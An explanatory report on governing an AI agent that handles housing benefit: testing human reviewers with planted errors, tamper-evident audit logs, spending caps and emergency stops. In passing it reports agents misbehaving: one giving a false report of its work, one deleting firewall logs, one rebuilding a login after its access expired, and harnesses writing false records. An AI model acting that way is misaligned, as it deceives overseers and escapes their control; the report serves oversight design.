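A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors officials catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Reviewing 1,000 old files with 100 errors planted among them would take the three officials about 15 working days, which the city can schedule while its programmers are still testing the agent.

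Testing should continue after launch, because officials may pay less attention once the agent has been right for months. Two planted files a day would take 40 minutes of officials' time and add up to 100 in 50 working days. Officials should know that the city plants errors but not which files contain them. The software must mark these files in a way officials can't see, so that no letter goes to a real household and no money moves.

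The city should examine results for each official as well as the average. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a hospital pilot, some physicians changed 1.9% of the words in AI-written notes on average, while others changed up to 69.3%. Officials should also see their own results. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

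Planted errors can't reveal every problem. For example, if the agent refuses foreign applicants slightly too often, each refusal may look reasonable to the official who reads it. Finding that pattern requires comparing outcomes across many cases, or running the same file through the agent twice with only the nationality changed.

### Signs that review has failed

Between tests, the city's ordinary records can show early signs that human review isn't working. Most of these signs could also have an innocent explanation, so each needs a follow-up before anybody draws a conclusion.

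| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Officials almost never overturn a refusal | The agent makes very few mistakes | Check whether they catch planted errors |
| Reviews last only seconds | Some refusals are obvious, such as duplicate applications | Look for documents that nobody opened |
| The same reasons appear in many files | Many refusals rest on the same rule | Check whether the reasons cite figures from the file |
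| One official overturns far fewer refusals than the others | That official gets easier cases | Assign cases at random for a month |
| Overturned refusals become rarer late in the day | Harder files arrive in the morning | Plant errors in the last hour of a shift |
| Many appeals succeed | Applicants send new evidence | Count the appeals that succeed on the original file |

Knowing what overturn rate to expect also helps. Suppose 5% of the agent's recommended refusals are wrong and officials catch 60% of these. They would overturn 3% of refusals, or about three of the 100 that one official reviews in a week. Even a careful official would overturn none in about one week in 20. Overturning none in a month would be extremely unlikely unless the agent had improved or the official had stopped checking.

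A high overturn rate isn't a good target either. If managers demand more disagreement, officials can supply it by overturning sound decisions.

### What the gate can demand

At the same rates, three of the 60 refusals recommended each day are wrong. The officials catch 1.8 of these and miss about 1.2, which adds up to 300 wrongly refused households over 250 working days. If the officials caught only a third of the errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, the number would be 500. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

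If the city required only a named official, the agent would pass in either case. The city can instead require a test before launch showing that reviewers catch a preset minimum share of the agent's errors under normal working conditions. It can also require that people be able to appeal to an official who had no part in the first decision.

The minimum catch rate is a judgement about how much risk to accept. One way to choose it is to give the same test files to officials who work without the agent. If 2% of their refusals are wrong, they do about as well as the agent and its reviewers together, whose 1.2 wrong refusals out of 60 are also 2%. If only 1% are wrong, launching the agent would double the rate of wrong refusals.

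Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that nobody should rely on officials' oversight if they fail the test. The city may still be able to use the agent. Halving the agent's error rate would reduce the wrong refusals that officials miss from 1.2 a day to 0.6, even if the officials did no better. Adding a second reviewer would reduce them to about 0.5 if the two made independent mistakes, but it would take another 20 hours of work a day, and both would probably miss many of the same difficult errors. The city could also let the agent assemble the file and leave the whole decision to an official.

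A reviewer who reads more carefully still won't catch an error that the file doesn't reveal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the detectability of errors among the things effective oversight depends on, along with the overseer's ability and the interventions available. For example, a well-forged payslip may look perfect, and only the employer's records will show that it is false.

The applicant is often the person most likely to notice a wrong income figure. The city could send its figures to the household before making a refusal final and allow two weeks for corrections. This would catch some mistakes cheaply, but it would delay the decision, and a household in crisis may not open the letter.

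Appeals have the same weakness. Green objects that a right to human intervention after a decision relies on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. If a quarter of the wrongly refused households appealed and won, uncorrected refusals would fall only from 1.2 a day to 0.9. Appeals therefore can't make up for a poor catch rate. They do provide useful evidence, because an appeal that succeeds on the original file identifies a mistake that both the agent and the first official made.

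### Who takes the blame

Some critics think the reviewer's real function is to take the blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

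Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for following an improper process. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

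The four conditions help divide the blame more fairly. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it. An official with 90 seconds per file and no access to the payslips doesn't meet that standard. Responsibility then falls on whoever set that time limit, and the launch records should name that person.

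A measured catch rate also makes it harder for managers to claim that errors were unexpected. If the city launches knowing that officials catch 60% of errors, it has accepted a forecast of about 300 wrong refusals a year. The manager who approves the launch should sign that forecast. When one of those refusals comes to light, the manager can't fairly treat it as one official's lapse.

But the city could also use the planted-error test as another way to blame officials. If one official catches far fewer errors than colleagues with the same workload, more training or a different job may be reasonable. If all of them catch about 60%, disciplining the lowest scorer won't help, and the city has to change the task or the agent.

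These checks also don't settle whether the city should use an agent for housing benefit at all. Green proposes that a public agency justify that choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get democratic approval before adopting the system. The city could publish its planted-error results as part of that evidence, so that councillors and tenants' groups know how many wrong refusals to expect before deciding whether to support the launch.

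## Keeping an audit trail the agent cannot alter

When a household appeals against a refusal, the official hearing the appeal has to find out what the agent did with the file, perhaps months earlier. Staff have to do the same when a payment goes to the wrong account. They need an audit trail, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events with the approvals and waivers behind them. "Tamper-evident" means that any later change can be detected. Many organisations have most of this information, but it is scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and email threads.

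### What one entry has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must be able to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Even in a log with many events, one missing field can make it impossible to determine compliance. If the log records that the agent queried a database but not what it requested, nobody can tell whether it looked up the right household.

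This is a complete entry for one payment by the housing-benefit agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48,213, on 4 March 2027 at 10:42:09 |
| Agent and version | Benefits agent 1.4, with the exact versions of its model, prompt and tool list |
| Authority | Official 118 established arrears of $240 on 2 March; the city's policy lets the agent pay up to $300 |
| Inputs | The arrears record and the tenancy agreement, each with its location and a fingerprint of its contents |
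| Tool call and arguments | "Pay arrears", case 20417, $240; the harness added the account on file, ending 6630 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 7: within the limit, arrears on record, account matches, no earlier payment |
| Human approval | Not required for this payment |
| Result | The payment system accepted payment 88140 at 10:42:08 and will hold it until 17:00 |
| Chain | Fingerprint of entry 48,212, and this entry's own fingerprint |

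The version matters because the city may change the prompt several times a year, and an investigator has to know which version was in use. The approval field needs an explicit "not required", since a blank could also mean that the software failed to record an approval. When the payment system releases the money at 17:00, the harness adds a new entry without changing this one.

The log also needs to include requests that failed. If the agent asks for $340, is refused, and then asks for $300, the second request looks routine unless the first is on record.

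When a person must approve an action, the entry must show exactly what they approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a firm whose policy requires prior approval for every document its agent emails to outsiders. The agent sends one to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in its chat window. But the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and file, so the email broke the policy. For a change of bank details, the city should record the official's identity and the full account number they approved, and take both from the system where the official made the change.

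### Who writes the log

The agent's account of its work can't serve as the record, as the false report from Replit's agent showed. The harness should write each entry from the request it sent and the reply it received. That way, if a payment times out and the agent tells an official that it went through, the log still shows the timeout.

The harness should also log the request before sending it, and send it only if the log's storage confirms the entry. Otherwise, a crash just after sending could leave a payment unrecorded.

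The log should be kept in a separate account that neither the agent's tools nor its sandbox can reach. The patching agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider could do so only because it had write access to them. The harness's credential should let it add entries but not change or delete them. Ideally, the city's auditors or security staff would administer the account, because the team that runs the agent may want to hide its own mistakes.

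### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters, and changing a single digit of the text changes the fingerprint completely. In a hash chain, each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, and its own fingerprint is computed from its contents and that stored fingerprint.

A toy version calculates each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding the payment and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from 0.

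| Entry | Original payment | Original fingerprint | Payment after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 | 240 | $140 | 140 |
| 2 | $85 | 805 | $85 | 505 |
| 3 | $190 | 605 | $190 | 705 |

1. The harness writes the three entries, and the chain ends in 605.
2. Somebody changes the first payment from $240 to $140.
3. A checking program recalculates the first fingerprint and gets 140. The second entry still stores 240 as its predecessor's fingerprint, so the program reports a break.
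4. The culprit covers this up by recalculating every later fingerprint. The chain is now consistent again, but it ends in 705.
5. An auditor who wrote down 605 at the time can see that someone has rewritten the log.

A forger could adjust another payment to make such a simple sum end in 605 again, but nobody knows a practical way to change the records and keep the same SHA-256 hash.

Detecting a replaced log depends on someone outside the system keeping an earlier copy of its latest fingerprint. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that follow a language model's instructions, includes a chained log and notes that an attacker could still delete the whole log or replace it with a new one. It therefore periodically signs the latest fingerprint or stores it with a separate service. The interval determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. If the city's agent makes 4,000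 entries in an eight-hour day and the harness sends the fingerprint to the auditors every hour, up to about 500 entries could be lost this way.

Keeping the log's fingerprint on another of the department's own servers adds little assurance. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when only the operator controls a log, everyone else still has to trust the operator. The paper suggests using outside timestamping services or public logs.

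### What an intact chain does not prove

A chain can show that nobody has changed the entries since an outsider received the fingerprint, but not that the first entry was true or that the harness left nothing out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another chained logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

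Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, sometimes rejects a model's reply, for instance because it contains several tool calls at once. It then records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records still looked orderly.

Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, the best of three AI readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%.

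A second record from an independent source works much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model, as well as the programs and file changes on the machine, in a ledger that the harness couldn't write to. They then compared the two records in both directions. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record had been fabricated or changed. The comparison exposed all 28 false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about fabrication on 84 clean records. These were short coding tasks, and the method cannot detect every false record. For example, if the harness gives the model false information, the ledger will contain the same falsehood.

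None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. But the city's payment system and bank already keep their own logs of every transfer, so a short program can match the day's payments against the agent's log each evening.

An unmatched payment doesn't by itself show what went wrong. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a signed log lists three emails while the mail system shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Giving the agent its own account, which the limited-access gate already requires, rules out the last possibility as long as no person has the credentials.

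### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, including the housing-benefit agent from December 2027, but specifies little about what the logs must contain. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, so a benefits office has to choose its own.

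Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19*, which activeMind.legal reproduces. Article 26, on the European Commission's site, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles require a period that suits the system's purpose, and data protection law can change it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

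Six months is too short a time to keep records of many decisions about people. If a household can challenge a refusal for a year, the city needs to keep the record for at least that year and then until any appeal is over.

The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued to federal agencies on 21 August 2026, states that using an AI platform does not "in and of itself" create a federal record. Whether material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, for example whether staff rely on it in a decision, circulate it or build it into an agency system. An audit trail that the agency captures and uses in an investigation is probably a federal record, unlike a log of queries that one employee keeps as a reminder, which is probably a personal file. The agency may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule.

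An agent still needs logs. The memo covers only the Federal Records Act, and the five common uses it describes all involve an employee asking for something, such as a summary or a draft. Because a federal benefits agent would feed directly into decisions, much of its audit trail would probably count as records. A city has to check its state's law instead.

### Technical standards

According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the main international standard for AI logs will be ISO/IEC 24970, which reached its final draft in spring 2026. A European companion, EN 18229-1, is meant to support compliance with the AI Act. Zhao and colleagues found that both were still awaiting approval in September.

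VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German technical association, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, with log fields that include errors, retries and escalations. It doesn't impose a fixed format, so two compliant products could produce logs that are hard to compare.

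The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft on agents' identities and permissions that requires tamper-evident logs with at least seven fields. As Zhao and colleagues point out, these include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A payment log that met only this minimum could leave out the amount and the account. OWASP, in its top ten for agentic applications, does ask deployers to log such details.

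All of these focus on the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is a reason for the city to log the official's provisional decision and the documents they opened, as well as the agent's recommendation.

### The reconstruction test

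A reviewer can find out whether the trail is good enough by trying to use it. Before launch, the city can run the agent on invented households for a week and then test the log:

1. Somebody outside the project picks ten actions at random, five payments and five recommendations. They pick from the payment and case systems, because an action missing from the agent's log could never come up in a sample from that log.
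2. A reviewer who didn't build the agent receives the trail and the documents it refers to, with no help from the developers or the agent.
3. The reviewer has 30 minutes per action to establish every field in the payment entry. For a recommendation, they also rerun the saved script on the saved documents and check that it gives the same income.
4. The reviewer then picks five entries from the log and confirms that the payment or case system shows the same action.

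The agent fails the gate if any action is still unexplained when the time runs out. The city can choose another time limit, but it should set it before the test.

Sampling ten actions is enough to expose a badly designed log but not an occasional gap. If a tenth of the actions had no usable record, all ten checks would still pass about 35% of the time, and if one in a hundred had none, about 90%. The evening match covers every payment, so it protects better against rare omissions.

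The reviewer should also attack the log. If the reviewer uses the agent's credentials to try to change an entry, the attempt should fail. If the reviewer alters an entry in a copy of the log, the checking program should report that entry. Payments should stop when the reviewer disconnects the log's storage.

### Does a control that prevents nothing deserve to be a gate?

The published lists disagree about logging. One objection to requiring it before deployment is that logging doesn't prevent harm, so a company with one month left before launch might protect more people by spending that month on prevention.

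Nian and colleagues reply that deployers rarely have to choose, because the software that checks a request before it runs can record it at the same time. Their own tool did both with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, or about 33 seconds a day across the city's 4,000 daily tool calls. The log would also need little storage, about 200 gigabytes a year at a generous 200 kilobytes per call.

An audit trail can also limit harm once someone notices a mistake. Suppose the agent miscounts redundancy payments in 2% of cases and nobody notices for 50 working days. By then it has handled 20,000 cases and got 400 wrong. If the log includes each script and its figures, staff can search for the faulty calculation and reopen only those 400 cases, which takes about 133 hours at 20 minutes each. Without the log, they would have to reopen all 20,000, which takes almost 6,700 hours. In practice the city would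 probably wait for complaints, and many affected households would never make one.

Nobody can reliably recreate this evidence afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides a signal in the text a model generates, so an investigator can later work out which of several agents wrote each passage. With all identifying labels removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% of passages correctly. It also can't show whether anyone approved an action.

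Privacy is the more serious objection. After a year the log would cover 100,000 cases, and if it contained copies of the documents, a thief could get all those households' financial records from one place. The log would also show how long each official spent on every file, which managers could use for surveillance. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data protection rules but don't offer a worked-out solution.

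The city can reduce the risk by leaving documents in the case system and logging only their locations and fingerprints. A fingerprint of something short, such as a monthly income, gives little protection, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all plausible incomes and look for a match. The software should therefore mix in a secret value before calculating each fingerprint.

The city can encrypt the personal details that have to be in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, erases such details after the retention period without breaking the chain, because the chain's fingerprints don't depend on the encrypted text. The log still shows that the agent made a payment and that the policy allowed it, but not whose finances were involved. Nobody can fully reconstruct the case after that, so the city has to keep the details until the deadline for an appeal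 has passed.

These objections are good reasons to keep the log small, but they don't justify launching without one. A household that loses its home through a wrong refusal may have no other way to show what happened, and it never agreed to that risk. The gate should require enough logging to pass the reconstruction test, and the city should have to justify anything more, such as keeping every word the model produced. For an agent that files receipts, the expense system's history and a few extra fields from the harness may be enough.

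## Capping spending and running time, and stopping the agent

A deployer needs separate limits on what an agent costs to run, what it may pay out, and how long it may run or how many steps it may take. These limits can stop an agent that repeats a failed request all night, whereas an audit trail can only show the repetition afterwards.

| Limit | What it counts | Setting for the housing-benefit agent | What it misses |
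|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Charges for the model and other services that bill by use | $2 a case and $400 a day | A payment to the wrong household |
| Payouts | Money sent to other people | $300 a payment and $5,000 a day | A loop that never pays anybody |
| Steps and time | Tool calls and minutes | 40 calls and 15 minutes a case | One very expensive call |

These settings assume that each step costs about $0.05 in model charges. At ten steps a case, a normal case costs $0.50 and a normal day of 400 cases costs $200, so the caps leave room for difficult files and busy days. How much room to leave is a judgement about risk tolerance.

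A step limit can't replace a spending limit, because the price of a step varies too much. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases in which agents overran their budgets, and mentions a single model call of up to two million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that call would cost up to $10, five times the city's limit for a whole case. In Khan's own tests, the step limits built into popular agent frameworks let spending reach as much as 1,395% of a money cap, though the sums were trivial because the cap was only about half a cent.

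A step or time limit is useful even when spending is low, because an agent stuck in a loop may cost only a few cents and still keep a family's application waiting all day.

### Runaway agents

A 2026 report on AI risk by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes an agent that ran up a $50,000 cloud bill. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the case, and a company blog post, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), retells the details. A financial services company was using the agent to reconcile its ledger, and no attacker was involved. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which also disrupted live transactions.

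That is about 250 calls and $830 a minute. A $200 cap would have ended the loop after about 60 calls, or roughly 15 seconds. If a person had taken five minutes to respond to an alarm, the loop would already have spent about $4,000.

A prepaid balance limits an agent's spending only if nothing refills it automatically. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*. The agent paid from a prepaid wallet, but according to Churchill's *The token wallet that refilled itself* (2026), the wallet charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever it ran out.

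Khan's catalogue suggests that such loops are a recurring problem. Repeated retries were the largest category, with 27 of 110 entries, although two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Khan searched public issue trackers for complaints about cost, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are.

### Why an alert is not a cap

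Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop at 18:00 on a Friday and makes 30 calls a minute at $0.05 each, which costs $90 an hour. If nobody looks until 08:00 on Monday, 62 hours later, the bill is $5,580. A $200 cap would stop the loop within two and a quarter hours. An alert at $200 would only send a message, so if nobody read it until Monday morning, the company would still pay $5,580.

Even when somebody is on duty, alerts can arrive late because many of them rely on the provider's billing data. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers, 2026) puts the delay at roughly a day. In the Friday example, data 24 hours old would show a bill of $200 when the company had already spent about $2,360. Wiggers also reports that in May 2026 an agent set up $6,531 worth of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours, so the whole loss could have occurred before the first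 figures arrived.

The harness should therefore keep its own running total of spending. Each reply from the model normally comes with a count of the tokens used, which the harness can multiply by the price per token. Staff should compare the total with the actual bill every month, in case the price has changed or the counts are incomplete.

Even an enforced cap can fail if it resets automatically. A $200 daily cap that resets at midnight would let the Friday loop spend $200 on each of four calendar days, or $800 by Monday morning. Once an agent has reached its cap, it should stay stopped until a person has found out why. The limit of $2 a case stops this kind of loop much sooner, ending the case after 80 seconds at 30 calls a minute, and the agent can carry on with other households.

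The harness can only count calls that pass through it. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose Amazon cloud bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models, running up a $14,000 charge in a single day. A cap in the agency's own software would not have helped, because the attackers' calls never passed through it. Dehghantanha's survey lists running up a victim's bills, which it calls "Denial of Cash", as a goal of attacks on agents.

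A deployer should therefore also set a cap with the provider, if one is available. Khan rates caps on the provider's servers above caps in the customer's code because faulty code can't bypass them. But one provider's cap doesn't count money spent with another, and it may not distinguish between agents that share an account, so the city needs both kinds.

### Reserving money before each call

A single agent that checks its total spending after every call can overshoot its cap by at most the price of one call. At $0.05 a call, that doesn't matter. Agents that share a budget can overshoot by much more.

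Suppose 20 agents share a budget with $5 left. Each checks the balance, finds $5 and starts a $5 task before any of the others has recorded its spending. Together they spend $100, which is $95 over budget, although every check was correct when made.

The harness can prevent this by reserving money before each call:

1. It locks the shared balance, so that no other agent can use it for a moment.
2. It works out the most that the call could cost and subtracts that amount. If the balance is too low, it refuses the call.
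3. It unlocks the balance and makes the call.
4. When the reply arrives, it returns whatever the call didn't use.

With $5 left, the first agent reserves all of it and the other 19 have to wait or stop.

Khan tested this with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units and made calls costing 23 units each. Without a lock, the three agents together spent 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, they never exceeded the budget. However, the harness reserved 31 units per call to be safe, so it allowed only one call when the budget could cover two.

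Cautious estimates waste part of a budget in practice too. In another of Khan's tests, an agent with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents completed 22 and had the other 18 refused, even though almost a fifth of the money was unspent. Counting tokens exactly before each call nearly removes the waste but adds one to two seconds each time. That delay would be acceptable for the housing-benefit agent, since ten calls would add at most 20 seconds to a case.

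Reservations can also be too small. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it, but the usual output limit doesn't cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's setting for the amount of reasoning and using the reservation as a second layer.

Sometimes the harness sends a call and gets no reply, so it can't tell whether the provider will charge for it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, then counts the full amount reserved for the call as spent unless it has a better measurement. The paper also notes that if the accounting fails after an action has taken effect outside the system, correcting the accounts doesn't undo the action. This matters most for payments, which need a reservation before the bank receives the instruction.

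### Limits on what an agent pays out

Under the city's limit of $300 per payment, the agent could still pay $300 a hundred times, so the city also needs a daily limit. If the agent normally pays about $3,000 a day in arrears, a daily limit of $5,000 cuts the most the city could lose in a day from $120,000 to $5,000.

A limit per recipient reduces what one fraudster can collect. The software should count payments by bank account rather than by case, because one person could file ten applications with the same account number. But some landlords receive their tenants' benefit directly, and one with 50 tenants may be owed several payments on the same day. The city could give landlords a higher limit after an official verifies their accounts.

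The safest place to enforce the daily limit is outside the harness. The city could open a separate bank account for the agent's payments, with no overdraft, and top it up to $5,000 each morning. Then a faulty harness couldn't pay out more than the account holds. A person should have to approve any extra transfer during the day.

When an agent shops for a user, the seller and the bank also need to know what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, records this in signed documents called mandates. If the user is present at the purchase, they sign for the exact basket and price. If they won't be present, they sign conditions beforehand that the purchase must meet, such as a maximum price and a deadline. The signature makes later changes detectable. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched the same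 month, uses a payment token that works for only one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time.

These records help settle a dispute about a single purchase, but they don't limit total spending. An agent with 20 valid mandates for $200 each can spend $4,000, so the deployer still has to cap the total. Khan describes a payment service called ATXP that enforces such a cap by rejecting the agent's requests once its wallet is empty.

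The housing-benefit agent pays by bank transfer, and there is no shopper to sign a mandate. The official's record of the arrears serves the same purpose, since it specifies the household and the amount before the agent can pay.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers had to learn to limit fast automated spending long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, ordinary software caused Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, to send faulty orders to the market for 45 minutes. The firm ultimately lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

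The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. An obsolete function on that server kept sending orders without checking whether earlier ones had already bought or sold enough shares. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

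Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Senior staff noticed the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the underlying error, but nobody acted on them.

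Some trading groups also had limits on the positions they could hold, but these did not count orders still waiting to trade. The 20 agents that share $5 fail in the same way, because each counts only what the others have already spent.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required better controls than Knight had when it suffered its losses. Under the rule, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds" (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). Knight's compliance staff had checked that the firm's existing controls worked as intended, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the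 first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule requires a limit but lets the broker choose the amount, and a good no-go requirement for agents should work the same way. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explain that if any electronic system helps to execute an order, the broker needs automated controls that act before the order goes out. The broker uses "reasonable business judgment" to set the dollar limit, but should be able to show why it chose that figure and how the figure meaningfully limits its exposure.

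Brokers still make mistakes with these controls. FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists examples in its *Market Access Rule* guidance, including unreasonable limits, temporary increases that firms never reverse, and reliance on a vendor's controls that the firm doesn't understand. A deployer that buys a finished agent could easily make all three mistakes.

### How to stop an agent

A spending cap won't stop an agent that does harm cheaply, for instance by leaving a child out of every household's calculation. Staff therefore need an emergency stop as well, and the order of its steps matters:

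1. **Halt new actions.** One switch makes the harness refuse every further tool call and model call. This is the fastest step, and it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.
2. **Withdraw credentials.** Staff disable the agent's accounts in the mailbox, the case system and the payment system. This blocks any route that bypasses the harness.
3. **Stop sub-agents.** Staff shut down everything the agent has started, including other agents, scripts and scheduled jobs. If they did this first, the main agent could start replacements.
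4. **Leave half-finished work in a safe state.** Staff find out how far each open case has got and hand it to a person.

The systems that issued the agent's credentials have to cancel them. Deleting the harness's copy isn't enough, because a sub-agent may hold another. Staff also have to block new logins, since Microsoft's agent once rebuilt a login procedure after its access had expired.

Many servers automatically restart any program that stops, which is useful after a crash but would undo an emergency stop. The switch therefore has to stay off until a person turns it back on. The harness also has to keep a list of every sub-agent and script it has started, or staff won't know what to shut down. The housing-benefit agent has no sub-agents, but it may run scripts on several virtual machines at once.

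The city's payment system holds arrears until 17:00 and then sends them, whether or not the agent is still running. An official who stops the agent at 16:30 because it is paying the wrong households must also freeze the held payments. If the log contains a payment request with no result, someone has to check in the payment system whether the payment went through before trying again, or the household may receive the money twice. The payment system can reduce this risk by rejecting a second request with the same reference number.

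Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the orders were still going out. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the faulty function there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The city should tell its officials to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

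It should also write down what justifies a stop, such as two payments of the same arrears or a payment that doesn't appear in the agent's log. Any official on duty should be able to use the switch without asking permission. An unnecessary stop slows the city's work for a few hours, so nobody should be criticized for making one in good faith. A manager should decide whether to restart the agent.

### Testing the limits and the stop

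Bain, a management consultancy, argues that a kill switch doesn't count until somebody has tested it. The city can test its emergency stop on invented households before launch. Someone on the duty rota who didn't build the agent should follow the written instructions for stopping it while 20 cases are running at once.

| Check | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Time of the last action in the mailbox, case and payment systems | No more than ten seconds after the official used the switch |
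| Use each of the agent's old credentials | Every system refuses it |
| Look for running scripts and scheduled jobs | None, and nothing has restarted an hour later |
| Wait until 17:00 | No held payment leaves |
| Give the 20 open cases to officials | They can finish all of them, and no household gets paid twice |

The tester should take the times from the receiving systems, because the harness may stop recording before the last action arrives. The first check gives the city a figure for "time-to-contain", which Dehghantanha proposes as a measure of an agent's security. In ten seconds, one or two calls would get through at the agent's normal pace of about eight a minute, and about 40 would get through at the pace of the $50,000 loop.

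The spending limits are quick to test. The tester can lower the daily cap to $1, start 20 cases at once and check that the total never exceeds $1. A similar test with dummy payments should cover the limits per payment, per day and per recipient. FINRA recommends that brokers regularly test their blocks in this way to check that they trigger.

How often to repeat the tests is a matter of judgement. The market access rule requires a review at least once a year, but an agent's tools and accounts may change every month. A sensible schedule would be a test after every change to the harness, tools or credentials, and otherwise every three months. At least one test a year should be at night or on a weekend, when the person who knows the system best is probably away.

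### When a cap interrupts vital work

One objection to a hard cap is that it can stop an agent at the worst moment. Suppose the housing-benefit agent reaches its limit at 15:00, and a family needs its arrears paid that afternoon to avoid eviction. The family may lose its home because of a cap that saved the city a few dollars in model charges.

Warning levels make this much less likely. At $240, or 60% of the daily cap, the software could notify the duty official. At $320, it could finish the open cases but accept only urgent new ones, with enough money reserved to complete them. It would stop completely only at $400. A normal day costs $200, so the warnings would be rare enough for people to take them seriously.

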